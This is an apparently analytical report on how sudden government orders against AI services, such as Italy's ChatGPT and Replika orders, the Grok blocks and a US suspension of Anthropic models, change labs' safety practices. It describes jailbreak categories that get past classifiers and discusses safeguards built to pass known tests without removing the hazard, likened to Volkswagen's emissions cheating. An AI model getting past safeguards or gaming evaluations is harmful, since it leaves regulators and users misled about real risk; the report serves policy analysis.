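# How sudden national enforcement actions change AI labs' deployment and safety practices

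## What a sudden enforcement action is and how to judge its effects

A sudden enforcement action is a government order, block or urgent request that stops or limits an artificial intelligence (AI) service within hours or weeks, before a full investigation ends. Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, acted this way against OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in March 2023. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexualised images of real people. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led the American AI company Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. All of these services returned within about a month. The governments and companies involved do not always agree on whether anyone was safer by then.

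Regulators usually investigate and publish a finding before imposing a remedy, but in a sudden enforcement action the remedy comes first. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the final decision on ChatGPT, came about 19 months after the order that stopped the service. The American case moved faster. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on a Thursday night about a weakness in Anthropic's new model, and the Commerce letter arrived late the next afternoon. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

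Lawsuits and general rules can have similar effects, but more slowly. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI (Scribner, *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, 2026). In China, a July 2026 rule led ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to pull their AI-companion apps (Stanciuc, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, 2026). Both cases are useful for comparison, but neither is a sudden enforcement action in the sense used here, because a judge has to rule on the Florida request and the Chinese rule applied to a whole industry.

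### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both frontier models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

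Safeguards are the measures a company takes to prevent harmful use of its model. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests and reviews past usage for patterns of misuse. It also runs classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Classifiers sometimes block harmless content and sometimes let harmful content through. Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin.

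A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one reaches only into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it suspects no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. If that is right, a government that looks hard enough will always find a jailbreak to act on, so finding one is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

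The problems with Grok and Replika were simpler. Replika, a companion chatbot that Italy stopped in February 2023, had no age check, and people used Grok's image feature to undress others in photographs. A company can add an age check or remove a feature without solving any open research problem, so one that doesn't is more likely unwilling than unable.

### Four forms of action

The earliest form of enforcement action among the cases here is the emergency data-protection order. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a national authority limit a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so a full limit effectively requires it to shut down. The Replika order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), relied on press reports of tests and on the Garante's own finding that sign-up asked only for a name,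 an email address and gender. The Garante's president may act alone when the panel cannot meet in time, but the measure lapses unless the panel ratifies it within 30 days. The order took effect on receipt. Replika's developer, Luka, had 20 days to respond and, as a foreign company, 60 days to appeal to a court.

This procedure does not physically cut off a service. In 2023 OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recorded. In January 2025, however, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's companies told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The regulator then imposed a limitation that it called "definitive" in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), although it had only just opened its investigation.

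In a network block, the government has internet providers stop traffic to a service, so people in the country lose ordinary access whether or not the developer agrees. Indonesia announced its block of Grok on 10 January 2026 and asked X, the social network that carries Grok, for clarification, according to Bernama's *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over AI-generated deepfake concerns* (2026). Malaysia's regulator sent notices on 3 and 8 January before restricting access, and it judged the replies inadequate because they relied largely on users to report abuse, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026).

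The US Commerce Department can require a company to get an export licence for a named item or activity by sending it an "is informed" letter. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires, and Commerce had earlier used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The letter to Anthropic also covered foreign nationals inside the US. This follows the logic of the deemed-export rule, which treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology on American soil as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of the order unprecedented.

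The letter's terms did not restrict American citizens' access to either model, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it closed both models to everyone. The legal theory is open to challenge. Rozenshtein thinks it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter put the licence requirement on the models themselves without singling out any dangerous output.

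The last form, the informal request, has no legal force. Officials ask a company to change a model or hold it back, and the company knows they could take stronger action. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says that before the letter to Anthropic, the administration asked the company to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic maintains that the weakness was minor.

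These forms leave very different records. The Garante publishes its orders, so anyone can compare what OpenAI did with what the regulator required. Commerce usually keeps "is informed" letters private, although parts of this one later became public. An informal request may leave no document, so any list of cases will undercount these requests.

Most of the actions ended in conditional lifting, where a government ends an order on stated conditions or in return for promises. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for ChatGPT, seven of them due by the end of April. Indonesia let Grok back after X submitted a written commitment, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Malaysia lifted its block two days after a meeting with X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia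 Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application* (2026). The Philippines restored access after a technical assessment that took less than a week, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026).

| Date | Country and service | Form | Time offline | What the government demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2023 | Italy, Replika | Emergency data-protection order | Order set no end date | Stop processing data of users in Italy |
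| 30 March 2023 | Italy, ChatGPT | Emergency data-protection order | About four weeks | Stop processing Italian users' data; later, nine conditions |
| 30 January 2025 | Italy, DeepSeek | Emergency data-protection order | Order set no end date | Stop processing data of people in Italy |
| 10 January 2026 | Indonesia, Grok | Network block | About three weeks | Clarification, then a written commitment to prevent abuse |
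| 11 January 2026 | Malaysia, Grok | Network block | 12 days | Technical and moderation controls |
| 16 January 2026 | Philippines, Grok | Network block | 5 days | Safeguards against sexualised image manipulation |
| 12 June 2026 | US, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-licence demand | 19 days (14 for some US users of Mythos 5) | A licence for access by any foreign national |
| By 1 July 2026 | US, GPT-5.6 | Informal request | None; limited release | Restrict the model to vetted partners |

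### Three results and five tests

A sudden action can lead to lasting improvement, meaning a measured fall in the hazard that persists after the order ends. It can also lead to superficial compliance, a visible change that satisfies the regulator but leaves the hazard largely as it was, or to market withdrawal, where the company removes, withholds or reduces the service in a country instead of changing it. The same order can produce a mixture, for instance when a company drops one feature and patches another.

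Telling a lasting improvement from a superficial one requires measuring the hazard before and after the action. For Grok, the same testers would have to try the same abusive prompts in early January and again once access was back, and count how many still produced an image. Adding a button or notice doesn't show that the hazard fell. None of the nine Italian conditions set a level of risk for OpenAI to reach, and the age gate that the Garante required relied on whatever age users typed in. Anthropic did publish a figure, reporting that its new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That is good evidence about one technique, though from an interested party, and much weaker evidence about the danger of cyberattacks in general. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined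 both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the order had less room to improve them.

The change also has to last after the order is lifted. A company feels the most pressure while its service is down, so evidence from six months after its return is much stronger than evidence from the first week. The Star's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) reports that the Philippine cybercrime centre promised to keep monitoring Grok, but a plan to monitor is only useful if results follow. A company can later loosen its safeguards without relapsing, as long as they still block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a different classifier to let through more harmless biology while still catching the harmful kind.

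The effect of an enforcement action depends partly on whether the lab also changes its product outside the country that ordered it. The Garante required OpenAI to offer several tools "at least" to people connecting from Italy, which left OpenAI to decide whether to offer them to everyone else. Scribner describes the same choice in the Florida case, where OpenAI could change ChatGPT nationwide, tailor it to one state or stop offering some services there. A national order also protects people whose own governments did nothing if the lab changes the product everywhere, but a local fix leaves the hazard in place for most of the world.

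Any benefit must be weighed against the harm to legitimate users, who lose days of service, useful features, or answers to harmless questions. Anthropic concedes that its new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. But Fable 5 was already restrictive before the government acted, so only the blocking added after 12 June should count as an effect of the order. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives "What is protein?" as an example of a question that triggered the model's filters.

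The remaining test is whether the change would have happened anyway, and it is much the hardest to apply.

### Separating the order from everything else

The Grok case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one enforcement action. Before Indonesia acted, xAI had already limited its image tools to paying users, and inquiries were open elsewhere, according to *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualised images* (Nangoy, 2026). *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that the company also faced scrutiny in the EU, Britain, France and India. The OECD's incident database entry, *Grok AI Blocked and Restricted After Generating Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*, adds South Korea and the US, along with technical restrictions that X introduced during the same episode. If Grok made far fewer sexualised images in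 February than in early January, Indonesia's block might explain the fall, but so might the prospect of European penalties, the risk of lawsuits, or embarrassment.

The blocks were also not independent. Malaysia followed Indonesia within a day, and a commentary by RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, described a regional pattern forming. If Indonesia's block made Malaysia's easier to order, part of the effect of Malaysia's block is due to Indonesia's.

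Publicity also makes an order's effects harder to isolate, because it can prompt regulators and companies to act at the same time. Press reports of tests on Replika prompted the Italian order, and Luka could read the same reports. ChatGPT had a data breach on 20 March 2023, ten days before the Garante acted (Law Society of Ireland, *Italian watchdog’s temporary block on ChatGPT*), and OpenAI had its own reasons to fix the problem.

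Only one government was involved with Fable 5, but it is still hard to tell whether its order caused the fix. Anthropic updates its classifiers as it learns of new jailbreaks, so it might have closed this one without an order. But Sacks says the company refused a request to fix it, and the company considered the finding minor, which is a reason to put other work first. So on either side's account, the order probably brought the fix forward. Whether the fix was worth having depends on how dangerous the weakness was, which the two sides dispute.

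A change probably comes from a government's order if it matches a demand only that government made, or if it appears only in that government's territory. An order did not cause a change that began before it. If competitors under no order made the same change in the same weeks, a common cause is likely, unless the order frightened them too. Company statements are weaker evidence, because a firm that wants to look responsible has reason to describe a forced change as voluntary, and one that wants an order lifted has reason to credit the regulator.

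### An illustration of the company's choice

A simple model can illustrate when a company under an enforcement order is likely to make a real fix, make a superficial patch or leave the market. Suppose the fix costs F, the patch costs P, and the market is worth V to the company. If somebody exposes the patch, which happens with probability q, the company loses L through fines, lost customers and renewed blocks. The patch's expected cost is therefore P + qL. The company prefers the patch to the fix when P + qL is less than F, and it leaves the market when V is less than both F and P + qL.

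If F = 10, P = 1 and L = 20, the patch has an expected cost of 1 + 20q, which equals the cost of the real fix when q is 0.45. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, the patch costs 5, and a company that looks only at money will choose it. At q = 0.6, the patch costs 13 and the real fix is cheaper. A larger threat lowers the chance of exposure needed to make the real fix cheaper. If L were 50, the two would cost the same at q = 0.18.

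The first prediction is therefore that lasting improvements should appear where somebody competent tests the product after it returns and can punish a failure. The change should be superficial where a government accepts a written promise and nobody checks that it is kept.

In a small market, a fix may never be worth its cost. If V is 8 and a fix costs 10, the company patches while q is below 0.35 and leaves once q is higher, so stricter checking drives the service out and never produces a fix. Withdrawal should therefore be most common where the market is small or the fix is expensive. Countries can avoid this by acting together, because a company pays for a fix once and can use it everywhere. Three countries worth 4 each are worth 12 together, which is enough to justify a fix that none of them could obtain alone, provided that they also check. By contrast, the order against Anthropic shut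 the AI models off worldwide and came from the company's home government, which made leaving hardly an option, so the model here predicts a fix or a patch.

The time a repair takes also affects which repair the company chooses. Suppose that each day offline costs the company 0.2, that a patch takes 5 days and that a real fix takes 30. The fix now costs 16 in total and the patch costs 2 + 20q, so the patch remains cheaper until q reaches 0.7. A higher daily loss therefore favours whichever repair restores the service soonest, and services that return very quickly should be more likely to have had only shallow changes than those that return slowly. Lifting the order conditionally ends the daily loss and gives the company time for a proper repair, but it also removes the pressure to make one, so its success should depend on inspections after the service is back.

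The model leaves out a lot. Some companies, and many of their employees, want to remove a hazard for its own sake. A company may also misjudge q, or a complete fix may be impossible, as Anthropic suspects is true of jailbreaks. If a complete fix is impossible, a government can get at most a partial reduction in the hazard, and it needs a measurement to know whether it got one.

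## Three views of what abrupt orders achieve

People who study regulation disagree about how companies respond to sudden enforcement. On the deterrence view, the company and its competitors become safer, because the company loses business immediately and the whole industry can see it. A more sceptical school expects what scholars call symbolic or cosmetic compliance, in which the company adds something a regulator can see, such as a notice or a policy document, but otherwise carries on much as before. On the exit view, companies leave the market or never enter it, and users are left with worse alternatives.

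AI enforcement is too recent to settle the argument, but governments have regulated factories, paper mills and car makers for decades, and economists have measured some of the results. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary enforcement, in which an inspection or finding comes before the penalty. Of the older cases here, only California's 2023 suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise was about as sudden as the orders against ChatGPT, Grok and Fable 5.

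### Deterrence

Deterrence depends on the size of a penalty and the chance of receiving it, as in the model of the company's choice above. Companies do not know that chance, so they estimate it from what the regulator does to others. An abrupt order should therefore be an unusually strong signal. The company loses revenue from the first day, whereas its lawyers can contest and delay a fine, and every competitor reads about the order. David Michaels, a former head of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had this mechanism in mind when he called his agency's press releases about offenders "regulation by shaming".

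Some of the best evidence that inspections make workplaces safer comes from California, where the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones not chosen. Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where an accident has just happened, and injury rates tend to fall after a bad spell even without a visit. The researchers took injury counts from workers' compensation claims. Companies also keep their own injury logs, but inspectors often make them keep fuller ones, so injuries can appear to rise after a visit.

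Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year than the comparison firms and 26% lower injury costs. There was also evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

Later work makes the size of the effect less certain. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they picked the comparison firms themselves. For that reason, a US Department of Labor review of the study rated its causal evidence as "moderate". The same three researchers then studied a federal programme that assigned inspections by lottery among 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures, which funded the trial, reports that over about four years serious injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces the lottery chose and by 4% at those that inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical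 significance (p = 0.07).

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version, reports a 9% fall in injuries over five years. The lower figure of 4% is not corrected for the 24% of comparison workplaces that OSHA inspected anyway, which probably explains part of the gap. A fall of 4% to 9% is worth having, but inspected workplaces still have most of the injuries they would have had without an inspection.

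Publicity may have a larger effect than inspection. In May 2009 OSHA standardised its practice of sending press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines when an inspection ended in large penalties. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others, and OSHA did not announce it. Workplaces with penalties just below the cutoff therefore resembled those just above it in almost everything except the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to measure how the publicity affected other workplaces nearby.

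Johnson's 2017 draft sets out the calculation. When a workplace's penalty was above OSHA's cutoff for a press release, inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. But OSHA applied the cutoff loosely, and crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each actual press release, a 73% fall from the average of 2.36 without one. Inspections that follow a death or several hospitalisations also became rarer. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, which suggests managers pay attention to companies like their own.

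The draft equated one press release with at least 40 inspections, and the published paper raised this to 210. The larger number seems to come from counting workplaces further away, since Johnson (2022) reports in slides on the paper that workplaces within 50 km improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. Both numbers rest on rather rough estimates. In one table of the published appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*, a penalty above the cutoff reduced nearby violations by 0.43, with a standard error of 0.25, so a 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

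Publicity also works only if somebody can act on it. Workplaces improved only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Customers can also apply pressure. Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. An AI lab's business customers could likewise switch to another model, and its engineers could leave. But people who use an image tool to undress strangers are unlikely to put that kind of pressure on its maker.

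Water pollution provides the clearest example of one company's punishment changing the behaviour of others. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill for discharging too much, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbours, so nearly all the effect came from the regulator's reputation. The data included only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000. In the second year the reduction was only about 27%, and the estimate was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

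Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect on the mills, which suggests that official disapproval, such as a request for clarification, will achieve little by itself. An order that closes an AI service is different because it costs the company money, quite possibly far more than $48,000. Speed seems to have mattered little. Regulators took more than five months on average to fine a mill after a violation, and the fines still worked. If AI labs respond as the mills did, a government could get most of the deterrent effect from a slower penalty, provided that companies believed it would come. The reason to act within days would then be to stop harm in the meantime.

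These regimes had several advantages that AI enforcement lacks. Each large mill had to report its discharges every month, and managers who lied could go to jail. Inspectors visited about once a year, so Shimshack and Ward could check whether mills reported differently when an inspector was present, and they found no sign of it. Mills and regulators also agreed on what to count, because each permit limited the oxygen the waste would use up in the water and the amount of suspended solids, both standard measures. AI has no agreed counterpart to a discharge limit. A regulator who wants to know how often a chatbot produces sexualised images of real people has to design a test, and two regulators who choose different prompts can get different results.

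Researchers studying 217 mills or several thousand workplaces can compare the ones a regulator punished with the ones it left alone. But only a handful of companies make frontier models, and they all follow the news about each other, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

The mills also knew how to comply. Shimshack and Ward treat violations as choices, because a mill that maintains its equipment rarely exceeds its limits by accident. An AI lab, by contrast, may have no complete defence against jailbreaks. Punishing it for lacking one might persuade it to delay a release or restrict a model to fewer people, but the lab still couldn't use a defence that nobody has invented.

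### Symbolic and cosmetic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea of symbolic compliance in a 1992 article about American civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but did not define it clearly, so employers had to work out what compliance meant and how to measure it, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains. Many created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, which were visible and easier to introduce than changes in who got hired and promoted. Edelman later extended the argument to the courts in *Working Law* (University of Chicago Press, 2016). Judges came to treat such offices and policies as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, so companies had in effect helped write the standard that courts applied to them.

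The same thing could easily happen with an abrupt order. An official with only a few days to act can't write a detailed technical standard, so they ask for "safeguards" or "controls" and leave the company to decide what those mean. The company responds with a new filter and a letter. By then users are complaining about the block, and the official needs a reason to lift it. The filter and the letter provide one, even if nobody has checked how well the filter works.

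In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, the law professor Krawiec (2003) made a similar case about corporate misconduct in general. American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. Krawiec argued that a company can easily imitate the outward signs of such a programme, while courts and regulators have great difficulty telling whether it works. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore buy the programme, continue the misconduct and face a smaller penalty. Honest companies also lose, because they have to pay for the same paperwork to protect themselves. Krawiec objected that the law rewarded sincere and cynical managers equally, though she did not think most managers were cynical.

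California's rule on preventing workplace injuries apparently had a much larger effect when inspectors checked what employers did as well as their paperwork. The rule requires employers to have a written injury-prevention programme. John Mendeloff of RAND, a research organisation, told ISHN, a trade magazine, that it had made workplaces slightly safer, and that the main reason the effect was small was probably that inspectors often read the document and went no further. When inspectors did look further and found that an employer had failed to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries, average injury rates fell by more than 20% over the next two years. They cited these failures in only about 5% of inspections. Some of the fall may have been a natural recovery, because workplaces with such failures had probably been doing unusually badly.

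In privacy law, researchers can compare a visible feature, the consent pop-up, with the hazard behind it, online tracking. Many websites place cookies, small files that let advertising companies follow a person from one site to another. EU law requires sites to ask first, and refusing should be as easy as agreeing. Early compliance was poor. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British sites and found that 50.1% had no "reject all" button. Only 12.6% had one that took no more clicks to reach than the "accept all" button.

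Banners have improved since then. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of sites with banners that offered a compliant "reject all" button rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. Rates were higher in countries whose regulators had done more. After the French regulator penalised Google and Meta in December 2021 for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, Google changed its banner across the EU. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, one author works for the French regulator, and the software missed nearly half of the banners that a manual check found. But the Google case is hard to explain without the penalty, so these results give some support to the deterrence view as well, although the improvement was slow.

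A refuse button is useful only if pressing it reduces tracking. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) counted the requests that websites sent to tracking companies. Sites with a cookie notice sent an average of 43.4 before the visitor clicked anything, 218.5 after the visitor accepted and 44.5 after the visitor refused. Refusing therefore avoids most of the tracking that accepting adds, but it does not end the tracking that starts before the visitor chooses. On 62% of the 602 sites where the researchers completed a refusal, tracking still rose above its starting level. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) found that nearly half of websites sent at least one tracking cookie to an outside company before getting consent, and that refusing made no immediate difference, although it helped on later visits. Tracking has improved much less since 2018 than the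 tenfold improvement in the number of buttons suggests.

Volkswagen went further and installed software in its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. The software detected a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road the controls did much less, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory test could not expose the cheating because the cars' emissions really were low during it. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the problem when they used portable equipment to measure emissions on ordinary roads.

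How American regulators handled Volkswagen's first response is especially relevant to AI. In December 2014 the company announced a recall of about 500,000 cars in the United States for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem. California's air regulator tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company could explain the results, and in September 2015 it admitted what it had done. If California had trusted the recall, the cars would have kept polluting with an official fix installed. The regulators got the truth by retesting under different conditions and threatening the company's access to the market.

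An AI company could end up with a similar product without meaning to deceive anyone. If a regulator complains about 50 abusive prompts and the company trains a classifier to block them, all 50 will fail on a retest, but slightly reworded versions may still work. A fair test needs prompts the company has not seen, and enough of them to estimate how often the classifier misses.

Sceptics can take this argument too far, because a notice or an age check is sometimes what the law requires. If a website breaks the law by making cookies hard to refuse, a prominent "reject all" button removes the violation. Part of Italy's complaint against OpenAI was that it had not told people how it used their data. Publishing that information answers that part of the complaint, even though the model stays the same. A working age check on Replika would have dealt directly with the danger to children, but one that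 accepts any birth date a child types in would not.

### Exit

ITIF (2022), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argues that European privacy law drives products out of the market and harms developers and consumers. It draws on *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The study found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In the study's economic model of the app market, long-run app use and consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay, were each about a third lower with the law than without it.

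The apps that never appeared may matter more than the ones that left. Developers can't easily predict which apps will become popular, so many try and a few succeed. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports a 47% fall in new apps and a fall of more than 40% in new apps that became successful, so the law seems to have prevented future successes at almost the same rate as future failures. These losses are easy to overlook because people don't complain about losing apps they never had. A company's quiet decision not to offer an AI model in a country would be just as hard to notice.

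The study gives much less support to the idea that users move to something worse. The NBER summary also reports that European apps became less intrusive. The estimate of lost consumer surplus excludes the value of that added privacy, so it can't show whether people were worse off overall. Some of the apps that left may have depended on collecting data that users would have preferred to keep private.

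The privacy law also differs from an abrupt order in two ways that have opposing effects. Developers had two years to prepare for the law, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had almost no time, which should make withdrawal more likely after an abrupt order. But the law applied to every developer with European users, while an order against one company leaves its competitors free to serve the users it has lost. Those competitors might expand, or they might worry about receiving a similar order.

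Evidence from older industries is mixed. Shimshack and Ward cite earlier research which found that steel mills that could expect heavy enforcement were more likely to close, and that companies moved production away from states with stricter rules. The Californian safety inspections had no such effect. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the comparison firms, a difference that could easily be chance, according to Levine. Putting a guard on a machine rarely threatens a company's survival. Companies are more likely to exit when the remedy costs a large share of what the product earns, or when they don't know how to provide it.

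The suspension of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, is the closest of these cases to an abrupt AI order. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of one of Cruise's driverless cars. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits with immediate effect. The department judged the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise denied. Two days later the company stopped its driverless service across the United States.

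What followed gives some support to all three views. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over after the crash, which fixed that specific fault. Its chief executive resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. During 2024 it returned some cars to the road with human safety drivers. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and move the work into driver assistance for ordinary cars.

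The suspension alone probably did not end the business. General Motors blamed the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition. Robotaxis had been losing money for years, and Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any regulator suspending it. But Cruise lost more than a year of driverless service while its main rival, Waymo, kept its permits and continued to carry passengers. Cruise also lost much of the trust it needed from cities and investors. Most likely, the suspension made General Motors unwilling to keep paying for a project that was already expensive and uncertain.

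Withdrawal can also be the right result when a product does more harm than good and its maker can't or won't fix it. Passengers in San Francisco could take a Waymo or a taxi with a human driver, so the end of Cruise did not obviously leave them with a more dangerous choice. The exit view is strongest when many people switch to something worse than the product that left.

The effect of closing a service can depend heavily on where its users go, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a service gives each user a benefit worth 10 but causes harm worth 12 to other people, for a net loss of 2. A government closes it, and some users switch to an alternative with no safeguards, which gives each of them a benefit worth 8 and causes harm worth 20, for a net loss of 12. The rest stop using such services. If s is the share who switch, the loss per original user is now 12s, which is more than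 the original loss of 2 if more than one user in six switches. If the alternative is safer, so that its harm is worth less than its benefit, closure helps however many people switch. A government therefore needs to know where users will go before it treats a closure as a success.

### The facts that would decide between them

All three views are compatible with a company announcing new safeguards a few days after an order, so the announcement is poor evidence for any of them. Measuring the hazard before and after the order can distinguish the first two views, provided that the company hasn't seen the test. If harmful outputs have become much rarer, deterrence is the better explanation. If the old prompts no longer produce harmful outputs but new ones do, the company has, by accident or design, made its system pass the known test without removing the hazard, as Volkswagen did with emissions.

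The views also differ on how long an improvement should last. The mills' improvement had largely faded by the second year after a fine, while the safety gains in California seem to have lasted five years. One possible reason is that a machine guard stays in place until somebody removes it, whereas a mill has to keep its discharges down every month. Maintaining AI safeguards is probably more like controlling discharges, because a company can loosen a classifier with a software update that no outsider notices, and has a commercial reason to do so if the classifier annoys paying customers.

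Competitors' behaviour is just as informative. If AI labs resemble paper mills, the ones that received no order should improve almost as much as the one that did. Edelman's work gives a reason to look closely at what they adopt, because symbolic measures also spread between companies, and several labs could adopt the same policy document without becoming safer. On the exit view, labs would delay models or not release them in some countries.

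Finally, somebody has to count the users who leave and find out what they use afterwards. The app study could measure how many products disappeared, but not whether any particular person was safer without them. This is even harder to measure for AI, because a person who loses access to a chatbot may switch to a competitor, reach the same service through a foreign connection or download a model that no government can recall. The company's own traffic figures would show only that the person had left.

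## Did the changes last? Italy's orders against ChatGPT and Replika

The Garante stopped Replika in February 2023 and ChatGPT in March, and both products changed within weeks. Enough time has passed since these two Italian orders to see what companies do once the pressure eases. The record on ChatGPT is unusually full because the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that ended its investigation, lists the regulator's demands and OpenAI's replies.

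### From the data breach to the return of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug made ChatGPT show some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. The fault lasted about nine hours and affected 1.2% of the subscribers active in that time, including up to 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed it the same day and reported the breach to the Irish regulator three days later, because it was about to open an Irish subsidiary. It did not tell the Garante, which learned of the breach from the press.

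The Garante's president issued the emergency order on 30 March, when about 1.8 million people in Italy were using ChatGPT each month. The bug was gone by then, and the order's main complaints were mostly unrelated to it. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for training models on that data. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages. These problems had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier, so the breach mainly drew the regulator's attention to them.

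On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order on nine conditions. OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the seven due by the end of the month, and Italians regained access that day.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did | Kind of change | Who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how their data trains the models | Published an explanation in its privacy policy and help centre | Information | Anyone visiting the website |
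| Let people, including non-users, object to training on data about them from other sources | Added an online form and an email address | Data handling | People in Europe |
| Let people correct false information, or delete their data if correction is impossible | Offered deletion and kept researching correction | Data handling, filtering of answers | People in Europe |
| Show the privacy notice before sign-up and on a user's first return | Added links and a welcome screen | Interface | General website; welcome screen in Italy |
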